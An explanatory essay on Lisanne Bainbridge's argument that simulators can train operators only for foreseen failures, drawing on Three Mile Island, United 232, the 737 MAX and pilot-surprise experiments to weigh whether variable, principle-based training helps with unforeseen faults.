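# Why Simulators Train Operators Only for Foreseen Failures: Bainbridge's Argument and Human Oversight of AI

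## Bainbridge's argument about simulators and unknown faults

A simulator imitates a plant, an aircraft or some other system so that people can practise running it. Simulators are most useful for rare trouble. A pilot or a control-room worker can practise handling an engine failure or a blocked pipe many times in an afternoon, at no risk, when years of ordinary work might bring one such event or none. But a simulator can reproduce only the failures that somebody has thought of. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, then at University College London, pointed out that this is a problem for automated systems, because companies keep people on to deal with trouble that the designers did not provide for. Her examples came from industrial plants and flight decks, but the problem affects anyone who supervises a machine and has to step in when it fails, including people who oversee AI systems.

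### The operator's job around 1980

By about 1980, automatic controllers and computers did much of the routine work in chemical works, refineries and power stations, and autopilots did much of the routine flying in aircraft. A plant might run normal production automatically and leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. The operator watched the automatic system and, when it went wrong, either called a more experienced colleague or took control himself (the take-over).

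Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, began with the designer's wish to remove the operator as unreliable and inefficient. She replied that designers make errors too, and that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves behind "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station had already prompted calls to remove operators from such systems altogether, as Strauch (2017) recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

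Operators who mostly monitor still need training, partly because physical skill fades with disuse, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swings around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

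Knowledge also fades. People quickly recall what they use often, and Bainbridge compares the operator's knowledge of the plant to a school subject someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not solve this, because trainees have no framework for storing the material and no habit of recalling it. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

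The operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing right now, which Bainbridge calls working storage. A person controlling a plant by hand keeps in mind the results of recent predictions and decisions, and this picture takes time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring has no such picture when he takes over, and if he must act fast, he acts on very little information. Yet a take-over usually means that something is already wrong, so Bainbridge says "the operator needs to be more rather than less skilled", and less heavily loaded than usual.

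Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system, raised its steering limit to silence some alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply, switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The swings look very like the oscillation Bainbridge described, though the mate's trouble may have come less from faded skill than from settings nobody had told him about.

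### From simulators to general strategies

Bainbridge discusses simulators in only a few paragraphs, under the heading of long-term knowledge. She first suggests that operators run the process by hand briefly every shift. If managers find that idea "laughable", she adds, they must give operators practice on a simulator instead.

Bainbridge thinks that how realistic a simulator needs to be depends on what it teaches. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Fast, accurate reactions require a high-fidelity one, and the company has to pay for it if the job demands such reactions. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to recognise faults that show in the settled readings, provided that the operator has time to wait for them to settle. If the operator has to recognise a fault from how the readings change over time, the simulator must show those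 changes.

However, as Bainbridge writes, "Unknown faults cannot be simulated". She adds that engineers may predict a fault without knowing how the system would behave under it, because it has never happened. For example, they might foresee that a certain valve could jam but have no data on how temperature and pressure would change over the following ten minutes. Whoever programs that fault into a simulator has to guess how the system would behave, and the trainee learns from that guess.

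Bainbridge concludes that training must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A general strategy lets an operator diagnose and stabilise a system without having to recognise a particular fault. As an example of how to teach one, she suggests presenting improbable events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Nobody can teach the unknown properties of a system, but people can practise solving problems with the information they have.

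Bainbridge does not think a good manual would solve the problem, because written procedures cannot cover every possibility and managers count on the operator to notice the gaps and fill them. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence". A Nordic research project on nuclear operators reached a similar view of procedures a few years later. Its final report, *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986), separates situations that designers can foresee and write detailed instructions for from unforeseeable ones, where they can give only general instructions such as bringing the plant to a safe condition, which in practice usually means shutting it down. Operators may hesitate to do this over something they do not understand, because they take professional pride in keeping the plant running.

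Operators get plenty of practice on the job in a plant where alarms go off all day, but almost none where the automation seldom needs help. Bainbridge therefore suggests, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Premises and conclusion

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Designers keep an operator in the system partly to handle failures that they did not foresee.
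2. An operator keeps the necessary skill only through practice, and a reliable automated system offers little of it. Unless the operator regularly takes manual control, the practice has to come from a simulator.
3. A simulator can faithfully reproduce a failure only if somebody has foreseen it and knows how the system behaves under it.
4. So no operator can rehearse the specific response to an unforeseen failure.
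5. So training should build general strategies, with known failures as the exercise material.

Almost by definition, nobody can rehearse for an unforeseen failure. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies because specific responses to such failures can't be taught, but this doesn't show that general strategies work. Whether a strategy learned on known faults still works on an unforeseen failure is a question about transfer of training, or how far skill gained in practice carries over to other situations. Only experiments can settle it. Her own example also leaves the question open, because the trainer knows about the event and only the trainee is surprised, whereas nobody anticipates an unforeseen failure, including the people who wrote the simulator's software.

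Bainbridge still recommends simulators for manual skill, fast reactions and practice in diagnosis. Later writers have called her argument the "training paradox", but she uses the word "paradox" for a different point, which is that automation gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone in on-line control, meaning someone already running the process from moment to moment. Better training in fault diagnosis would not remove that problem, because even a brilliant diagnostician who has been watching a quiet panel for six hours lacks a current picture of the process.

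### When a person should not take over

Because operators lack that picture, Bainbridge limits when anyone should rely on them to take over. The system should shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

Some failures develop within seconds and give no warning. Bainbridge's example is a pressurised water reactor, where even an up-to-date picture of the process would not help the operator. She asks for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they should not build the process. This conclusion follows quite directly from taking human limits seriously, but few later discussions of human oversight go this far.

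An intermediate case is a system that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight, but that fails slowly enough to leave some time to act. The operator may be able to "buy time" with manual responses drilled until they need no thought. This takes frequent practice on a high-fidelity simulator, and enough understanding of the system's failures to be sure that the drills cover every category of them. The second requirement is in tension with Bainbridge's warning about unknown faults. An unforeseen failure may still belong to a familiar category, in which case the drilled response could hold the system steady while the operator thinks, but she does not say how a designer would know that the list of categories is complete.

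Automatic shut-down avoids some of this difficulty because it can respond to a dangerous reading even when no one knows the cause. But it still depends on whether the designers chose the right readings to monitor.

### The fault-diagnosis experiments

Bainbridge's remarks on diagnosis rest largely on work by K. D. Duncan, A. Shepherd and E. C. Marshall, who spent the 1970s teaching people to identify plant failures from control panels. In *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels*, Duncan and Shepherd (1975) projected life-size slides of a mock-up panel. Each slide showed the pattern of readings that one failure would produce, and the trainee had to name the failure. The training added faults in stages and adapted to each trainee's progress. Trainees saw an average of 89 patterns in 30 minutes, far more than they would see in a working plant.

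A day later the experimenters tested 17 trainees on eight faults, each shown four times in random order. Thirteen trainees made no mistakes and the other four made one each, so the group got 540 of 544 diagnoses right. This is strong evidence that a cheap simulator can teach people to recognise faults. But the test included no faults from outside the training set, so it could not show what the trainees would do with one.

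The results suggest that trainees might have struggled with an unforeseen failure. They described very different methods. Some recognised patterns of alarms, while others checked instruments one after another, guided by rules of thumb about how the plant worked. Duncan and Shepherd also thought that trainees were using the fewest features that would distinguish the faults, and changing those features as the set grew. They counted this as a strength, because a diagnosis that needs few cues should be more reliable under stress, but it looks more like a weakness when the failure is unforeseen. Someone who has found the quickest way to distinguish eight faults has learned how those eight differ, and a ninth may well share a cue with one of them.

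Marshall and Shepherd (1981), in *A Fault-Finding Training Programme for Continuous Plant Operators*, developed the approach into a course for trainee operators, which they expected to work in power plants, refineries and oil platforms. Bainbridge cites them on the need for dynamic simulators when a fault becomes apparent over time. She takes the more important point from Duncan's 1981 chapter on industrial fault diagnosis, which is that simple recognition training does not prepare people for unknown faults or for choosing what to do about them.

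Teaching operators diagnostic rules might prepare them better. Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three methods of training for panel diagnosis in 1977, and Shepherd later used this line of research to advise industry. According to Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, trainees who diagnose by applying rules, unlike those who match patterns, can transfer the skill to faults they have not met before. There are usually five to ten rules. Under one, the operator scans the display for the place where the disturbance begins. In a plant without high pressure or recycling loops, symptoms travel downstream, so the source should lie near the symptom furthest upstream. Under another, the operator checks whether the automatic control in that area is working properly. If it is, and a vessel is too full while little flows out of it, something is probably blocking the outlet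 line.

Trainees learn one rule at a time and practise on problems they can solve with the rules learned so far. Shepherd warns that practice alone will not make them use the rules, because people drift into matching patterns. To prevent this, he hides every instrument reading until the trainee asks for it. The instructor can then infer the trainee's method from the order of the requests and correct someone who reaches the right answer by the wrong method. The trainee moves to a full simulator only after this stage.

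These rules are about as concrete as Bainbridge's "general strategies" get in the work around her paper, and they make the idea more plausible. But they are general only in a limited sense. The upstream rule assumes a certain kind of plant, and all the rules assume that the instruments are accurate. An unforeseen failure could make either assumption false. Shepherd's paper is guidance for training designers and gives no test scores showing how large the advantage on new faults is.

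The Nordic project gave nuclear operators a course in diagnostic rules. Goodstein reports that they were very satisfied to have a structured method for disturbances that few or no instructions covered. Their satisfaction is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the course would help them in an emergency.

### The paper's later standing

*Ironies of Automation* became one of the most cited works in its field. In early November 2016, Strauch counted 1,800 citations of it on Google Scholar, compared with 564 for Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's influential 1980 paper on flight-deck automation, which had raised many of the same concerns. He suggests that Bainbridge reached more readers partly because her paper was short and covered automated systems in general.

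Strauch considers the ironies unresolved and doubts that anyone will resolve them soon, because no developer can promise a faultless system and the public will keep wanting a person in charge. He also notes that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power have become rarer since 1983, which he credits to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Bainbridge's argument therefore concerns the failures that remain, and is not evidence that automation makes systems more dangerous overall.

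In his summary of Bainbridge's paper, he reports that unknown faults cannot appear in a simulator and that operators will therefore be less able to handle them. He does not mention the general strategies she recommended as a remedy in her next sentence. He himself thinks simulator practice prepares people for the situations they practise but may not carry over to ones that are merely similar.

One of his examples is an oil pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The controllers took them for signs of a column separation, a break in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The procedure for a column separation is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the hole. They called in supervisors, who agreed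 with the diagnosis. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, until a company employee at the site told them about the rupture, and over 800,000 gallons of oil spilled. Investigators found that the controllers' simulator training had become routine over the years and had not prepared them to recognise what they were seeing. However, a burst pipe is a foreseeable failure that any pipeline company can put in a simulator.

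## How failures are chosen for a simulator, and which are left out

A failure becomes a training scenario in three steps. First, somebody thinks of it, perhaps an engineer asking what happens if each valve sticks, or an investigator writing up last year's accident. Second, somebody judges it likely or serious enough to deserve part of the crew's limited simulator time. Third, the simulator needs a model that can reproduce it, meaning equations that still give the right readings when the system is behaving abnormally. The first step excludes faults that nobody has thought of, and the third excludes faults whose course nobody can predict, which are the two limits Bainbridge identified. The second step excludes failures that people know about but judge neither likely nor serious enough to include.

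### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

This type of reactor keeps its cooling water under such high pressure that the water stays liquid far above its normal boiling point. Only one tank, the pressurizer, should contain steam, and the operators used the water level in that tank to judge how much water the whole system held. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere reached saturation, the combination of temperature and pressure at which it boils. Pockets of steam, called voids, formed and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level reading rose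 while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and a large part of the core melted.

The operators at Three Mile Island trained on a simulator owned by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that this simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the coolant pressure dropped, so the operators could not have seen that pair of readings in training. A separate report on operator training by the Commission's staff traced this to the software, which could not model steam voids in the coolant system outside the pressurizer. Even an instructor who thought to simulate a stuck relief valve would therefore have shown the crew the wrong readings.

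The rest of the training did not fill the gap. According to the staff report, nobody had taught the operators about saturation conditions, so they were poorly prepared to work out from temperature and pressure that the water was boiling. Each drill covered one failure and stopped once the crew had carried out the immediate actions, the first few steps of an emergency procedure. But the operators at Three Mile Island went on misreading the plant long after those steps.

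The President's Commission found that these operators' training met the regulator's standard and that the plant's licence candidates scored above the national average. But the examinations were undemanding, since a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if their average mark across all sections was high enough.

### One failure at a time

The drills followed the way the government licensed reactors. Companies applying for a licence concentrated on the consequences of single failures, in which one component fails by itself. As a result, the President's Commission concluded, the training did not cover accidents in which two systems fail independently. Checking single failures is sensible for designers, because it makes them ask what backs up each part, but it leaves out combinations of failures that a crew might face.

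Training for single failures is appealing partly because there are far fewer of them than combinations. A plant with 100 components, each of which can fail in one way, has 100 single failures, 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2) and 161,700 triples. At half an hour per exercise, a crew can practise every single failure in 50 hours. The pairs would take 2,475 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the triples 80,850 hours, or about forty years. If every component can fail in two ways, as a valve can stick open or closed, the number of pairs rises to 19,800. Real plants also have far more than 100 components, and the order and timing of the failures can matter too.

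The number of possible pairs of failures exaggerates the difficulty of covering them, because in most pairs the second failure adds nothing to the training. If a valve jams while a lamp in the car park is out, operators only need training for the jammed valve. Engineers can remove such pairs and group many of the others by their effect on the plant. But they have to recognise which pairs can be removed, and before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a stuck relief valve combined with another fault might not have looked much worse than a stuck relief valve alone.

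Leaving out failures because they are unlikely can leave a crew with no practice in handling two failures at once. Suppose a system has 100 components, and each is out of order one-thousandth of the time, independently of the rest. Any particular pair is then out of order together only one-millionth of the time, so a training manager could reasonably leave it out. He could leave out all 4,950 pairs for the same reason, yet at any given moment there is roughly a 1 in 200 chance that at least two components are out of order.

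After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tried to change this. The aims of *Task I.A.4* in its action plan included realistic training on "multiple permutations and combinations of failures and errors". The NRC also wanted operators to get better at diagnosis and to know more about the plant in general, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended three years later.

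Studies by Brookhaven National Laboratory found that existing simulators were acceptable only near normal operating conditions and had significant weaknesses when the reactor system contained both steam and water, as it had at Three Mile Island. The NRC also explored a computer that would simulate a real accident faster than it unfolded and advise the operator what to do. After two years of research, NRC staff concluded that it was not feasible to build one that was both accurate and fast enough.

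Better training simulators were feasible but expensive. Analysts working for the NRC assumed that the industry would need 62 new ones, each matched to a particular site, at $7 million apiece. With training materials and decades of upkeep, the total came to about $1 billion. They estimated, mainly from engineering judgement, that the simulators would reduce operator errors by 30%, because they had no studies linking error rates to the realism of simulator training. The estimate was also an average over all kinds of operator error, so it is a poor guide to failures that nobody had programmed. The NRC gave the work high priority, and by the end of 1987 it required operators to take part of their licence test on a simulator that matched a real plant or on an alternative it had approved.

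### The warning from Davis-Besse

Three Mile Island is an imperfect illustration of Bainbridge's argument, because much the same failure had happened eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier than the crew at Three Mile Island, because the reactor was running at low power and they discovered the open valve after about twenty minutes.

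Managers at Babcock & Wilcox knew about the event. The company owned the simulator and taught part of the course for the Three Mile Island operators, but the course never covered the event.

The President's Commission found conditions at the company that made such an omission likely. The company's training department wrote its courses on its own, without formal syllabuses, and had little contact with the people who designed the plants. The instructors did not know exactly which operating procedures Three Mile Island was using.

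People could have foreseen this failure without imagining anything new, and the physics of boiling water was well known, but they left it out of the simulator. That is a weaker problem than the one Bainbridge described, and easier to correct. Managers could have sent the Davis-Besse report to the instructors, who could have described the misleading readings in a classroom while programmers worked on the software.

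### United 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in cruising flight, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, but 111 of the 296 people on board died (National Transportation Safety Board, 1990).

Engineers knew that engines could burst. The full accident report, made available by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022), lists 203 relevant cases between 1976 and 1983 in which parts escaped from an engine. But the aircraft's manufacturer, the regulator and the airline all considered a total loss of hydraulic control so unlikely that crews needed no procedure for it. The closest failure DC-10 crews practised was the loss of two of the three hydraulic systems, with the third still moving the controls. One bursting engine can disable all three. Multiplying the small probabilities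 of each system failing makes a total loss look extremely unlikely, but that calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently.

After the crash, the investigators had experienced DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. Engineers had programmed it to fly like the damaged aircraft and checked its behaviour against the flight recorder data. The pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft kept pitching up and down about once a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to produce the intended effect. Pilots could control the speed, the direction or the touchdown point separately, but controlling everything at once was virtually impossible. The investigators concluded that the landing manoeuvre "was not trainable" and that practising it would not have helped the crew to land successfully.

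By this point people had foreseen the failure and could reproduce it in a simulator, but they still had no reliable response to teach. The manufacturer wrote to DC-10 operators with the limited advice the trials had produced, and the FAA ordered an improvement to the hydraulic system. The change to the aircraft matters more here than the advice, because it fits Bainbridge's view that designers should not count on a person to rescue a system when no person can do so reliably.

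The crew nevertheless kept the aircraft flying long enough to reach an airport, and 185 people survived. The investigators thought the pilots' cooperation showed the value of the cockpit teamwork training that United had run for a decade. This is some support for training that is not tied to a particular fault, but it comes from a single crew. They also had help from a check pilot (someone who assesses other pilots) who happened to be travelling as a passenger.

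### The 737 MAX simulator tests

Boeing included the relevant failure in its simulator tests for the 737 MAX, but left out most of the warnings that would come with it. MCAS, an automatic function on the aircraft, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Before certification, Boeing used an engineering simulator to assess what pilots would do if MCAS operated when it should not. These were safety tests, not training sessions, but the resulting hazard rating helped determine what equipment, procedures and training the aircraft would need.

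According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's testers made the horizontal tail surface move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see a control wheel turning and the nose going down, and feel the control column getting heavier. The testers did not simulate a cause, such as a false reading from the angle sensor. On a real flight, that false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the tests had none of these distractions. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise a runaway tail surface and follow the existing procedure, and it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

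False sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric control of the tail surface and landed safely, so the situation was survivable. But the NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. It also compared the accident crews' difficulty with multiple alerts to the difficulty faced by the crew of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009.

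Boeing's list of failures included this one. Leaving out the cause saves testers a lot of work, because one scenario can cover every fault that moves the tail in the same way. This does little harm if all those faults look alike from the cockpit. Here they did not, so the tests could not show whether a pilot would pick the right procedure while dealing with several other warnings.

### Are most surprises foreseeable?

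Davis-Besse, the 737 MAX and the burst pipeline in Michigan suggest an objection to Bainbridge's emphasis on unknown faults. Most failures called "unforeseen" may be ones that somebody foresaw, or easily could have. If so, a company would do better to circulate its incident reports and improve its simulator models than to worry about faults that nobody can imagine. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors of eight investigations into the accident, supports this view. The auditors found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, but had not considered most of them important given its approach to licensing and design.

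The objection is strong, although hindsight makes it look stronger. Investigators start from the accident and search backwards for warnings, and in a large organisation's files they will often find some. An engineer reading the Davis-Besse report in 1977 had to pick it out from reports of other faults, many of which would never lead to anything serious. Still, a valve that sticks open and leads operators to turn down the emergency cooling should have stood out.

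In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in reply that the industry has already dealt with the known causes of error wherever possible, leaving only risks that nobody can anticipate. They draw on a safety plan from the European aviation regulator. They add that modern incidents seldom have a single source, because engineers would have found and fixed it, and that advanced aircraft can be in too many different states for anyone to check them all. The pairs and triples in the 100-component plant pose this last problem on a smaller scale.

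Their reply is right about the direction of change, but "only" overstates it. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after decades of progress in aviation safety, and both crashes involved a bad sensor, which is an ordinary fault. Hancock and colleagues describe the failures that would remain if companies acted on everything they knew, which companies don't do. A company with poor incident reporting probably has more to gain from fixing that than from preparing for the unimaginable. As it removes the failures it knows about, it should have fewer accidents, but a growing share of them will be ones that no scenario covered. Adding more scenarios of the same kind will help little with those accidents, unless practice on known failures also makes people better at handling new ones.

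## What practice on known failures does for new ones

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from flight simulators. Airlines already put their pilots through emergency drills, so researchers can change one thing about a drill and see the effect. In most experiments, pilots meet a failure they have practised but at a moment they do not expect. In a few, they have to combine things they practised separately. No experiment can use a completely unforeseen failure, because someone has to program the failure in advance.

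### Practised failures without the warning

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency presented in the form they knew from training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society whose journal published the work in 2013. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in forms the pilots had not seen before, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

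The emergencies were ordinary ones for an airline pilot: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that pilots took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less accurately when the event came as a surprise.

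Geven's explanation is that predictable drills don't train pilots to recognise a failure. If an instructor has announced an engine failure, the pilot practises responding to it but not working out that an engine has failed. The perfect scores on the familiar versions are therefore a reason to worry about how airlines test their crews. An airline that examines pilots only on rehearsed drills could give them all full marks and learn very little about how they would handle the same failure on a real flight.

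Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, pointed out that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Their own experiment included such a check. Twenty airline pilots learned a procedure for recovering from a stall and practised it with feedback from an instructor. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once knowing it would come at a certain landmark, and once believing that the stall exercises were over and that the next task was to judge how well the simulator reproduced false sensations of motion. The experimenters triggered the unexpected stall while the pilot was looking away to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

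A pilot recovering from a stall should lower the nose before trying to level the wings. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did this when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. The researchers scored four parts of the procedure, and 14 pilots got fewer of them right in the surprise run, while none got more right.

Although surprise made the pilots worse at the procedure, all 20 still recovered without coming near the aircraft's safety limits. Many had also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, because the practice had been too short to make them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that thorough drilling might have protected them from the effect of surprise.

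On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330, flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled after ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The crew did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Peake (2021) writes in *Legends of the stall* that the pilots had about 20,000 hours of experience between them. He adds that, according to the accident report, startle played a major role in both the loss of a stable flight path and the crew's failure to understand what was happening.

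Peake also describes the view, discredited by the accident, that pilots hardly need to practise avoiding stalls if the aircraft's control systems prevent them. This is reasonable only while those systems are working, and it leaves pilots unpractised in a situation they will meet only after the automation has failed. The accident therefore cannot show how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from missing practice. Distraction is also a more common problem on flight decks than either startle or surprise, according to an analysis, cited by Hancock and colleagues, of 4,773 incident reports over two decades.

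### Variable practice

In variable practice, the whole course consists of surprises like the ones Bainbridge suggested. The type, timing and details of the problem change from run to run, and the instructor does not announce them.

Varying the failures in practice should help pilots handle new ones. A pilot whose left engine always fails at the same speed can learn a fixed sequence of movements. When the side, speed and wind keep changing, only the effect of thrust and speed on control of the aircraft stays the same, so the pilot has to learn that. Mixing different failures also stops pilots from repeating whatever worked last time.

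Landman and colleagues ended their stall study by calling for research on unpredictable and varied training. Most of the same team published an experiment on such training in 2018, again with 20 airline pilots. The simulated aircraft was a light twin-engined propeller plane that most of the pilots did not know well.

When one engine of such a plane loses power, the other pulls the aircraft to one side and rolls it. Pilots counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (movable panels on the wings that control roll). Both work by deflecting air, so they become weaker as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, this plane's controls could no longer balance the full pull of a single engine. Pilots naturally add power when they are flying too slowly, but here that makes the imbalance worse.

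Each pilot flew 14 short runs, about 30 minutes of flying in all. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, and eight were low passes over a runway, four with a rudder failure and four with an engine failure. Ten pilots heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they flew each type of run several times in a row with few changes. The other ten practised the same types of failure but knew only that something would go wrong. The experimenters explained the failure to them after the first run of each pair, kept switching between types of failure, and changed details such as the timing and the wind. This variable group took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor might well have thought its training was going worse.

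The main test began on the runway of a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately, but nobody had taught them how to land with both. They could land by keeping their speed up all the way down or by coming in steeply with little power. Reducing power on the good engine also helped.

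Nine of the ten pilots in the variable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the group with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down somewhere else and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when the ailerons stopped working. As the aircraft slowed through 80 knots near the end of the flight, the variable group had the good engine at 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% for the predictable group.

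With groups of ten, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for it. If the type of practice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 180 experiments.

The variable group was not significantly faster at identifying the failures in the test, but its pilots found the events easier to understand and handled thrust and speed better. This suggests that they had learned the principle and not just become more alert. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant when the researchers excluded three of these pilots, who had lost control of the ailerons during practice and might have done better because they had already felt the danger.

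### How far the benefit reached

Before the landing test, the same pilots had faced a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders. From lift-off, the displayed airspeed fell below the true speed by an additional knot every second. A pilot could catch the error by noticing that the aircraft's pitch, climb rate and response to the controls did not fit such a low speed. The variable group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the other group took 136, but the difference was not statistically significant.

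This suggests that the variable group had learned how thrust and speed affect control but had not become better at handling surprises in general. Variable practice may therefore help only with the principles people practise.

The evidence for that limit is weak, though. The experimenters included the airspeed test mainly to check that the two groups were alike, and only nine pilots in each group had a usable time. A rough calculation from the averages and spread of the times puts the variable group anywhere from 15 seconds slower to 50 seconds faster. These results are consistent with either a large general benefit or none.

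The landing test has limits too. The pilots took it soon after the practice and nobody tested them again months later, so the results don't show whether the skill lasts as long as an airline would need. The variable group's training was both more varied and less predictable, and the experiment cannot show which of these helped.

Even so, the result offers a partial answer to Bainbridge's problem. Trainers cannot list every failure, but they may be able to list the principles that govern how a system behaves, which are far fewer. For example, a crew at Three Mile Island that understood when water boils under pressure could have made sense of many different leaks. Shepherd made a similar claim for his diagnostic rules, and the scores from the landing test support the general idea. Teaching the principles works only if somebody understands the system well enough to state them, and if the unforeseen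 failure still obeys them.

### Evidence-based training

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a broader version of this idea in Doc 9995, its 2013 manual on evidence-based training. ICAO reasoned that nobody can predict every accident, so airlines should train pilots in a limited set of competencies, such as decision-making and communication, that they can use in many situations. Landman and colleagues quote the manual's recommendation of "variations in the types of scenario, times of occurrences and types of occurrence".

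European regulators have taken up the approach. Their safety plan for 2014 to 2017 already favoured evidence-based and competency-based training, as Hancock and colleagues describe. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's page *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, the rules now require training on startle and surprise as part of evidence-based training, teamwork training, and practice in preventing and recovering from dangerous flight attitudes.

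There is much less evidence that such training prepares pilots for unforeseen failures. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2020 paper, written by two of them, which found no purpose-designed study confirming that the resilience part of European teamwork training works. Accident rates don't help much either. The airline Luxair noted in 2013 that accidents had become too rare to show whether a safety course was effective. An airline that expects one serious accident every 20 years would have to wait many decades to notice that a new course had halved the rate.

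In one study that Hancock and colleagues describe, observers watched 17 crews in simulator training and recorded 208 examples of "resilient" behaviour. Most were monitoring the aircraft or responding to events, which pilots do on any flight. The study had no comparison group, and the crews had chosen their own scenarios, although they did not know exactly what would go wrong or when. Such a count can show what crews do under pressure, but not whether training made them better at it.

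Experience is not a reliable substitute for training. Hancock and colleagues report that some pilots with few flight hours drew on past events to manage an unexpected one, while some with many hours did not. They suggest teaching pilots to connect what they have already seen with the situation they face.

### Can coping be taught?

Some researchers go further and hope to teach a general ability to cope with whatever happens. Hancock and colleagues are doubtful, arguing that a trained response to a threat would not be resilient because the pilot would be falling back on training.

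Whether practice on known failures builds resilience is partly a matter of definition. Hancock and colleagues use "resilience" to mean finding a new way to operate when a return to the old one has failed, so a rehearsed response does not count. But passengers need the pilot's response to work, whether or not it counts as resilience. Training can also help with improvisation, as it did for the pilots who used a principle they had practised to find a new way to land. Hancock and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that coping well in one situation does not always carry over to another, which is a stronger reason to doubt that practice on known failures helps with new ones.

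The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM tested a modest form of general coping, a routine for the first moments after a shock. Its three steps are named after a procedure for recovering an aircraft.

1. **Unload:** the pilots push back into their seats, breathe deeply and relax their muscles.
2. **Roll:** they say aloud what they can see, hear, feel and smell, without interpreting it yet.
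3. **Power:** they work out what to do, questioning their assumptions and the reliability of their information.

NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes a trial with 44 KLM pilots, who learned the routine in a classroom and then practised it in a simulator. For 19 of them, instructors had scores from before and after the whole course. The number who collected information well rose from 8 to 16, and the number who checked on their colleague rose from 4 to 13. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

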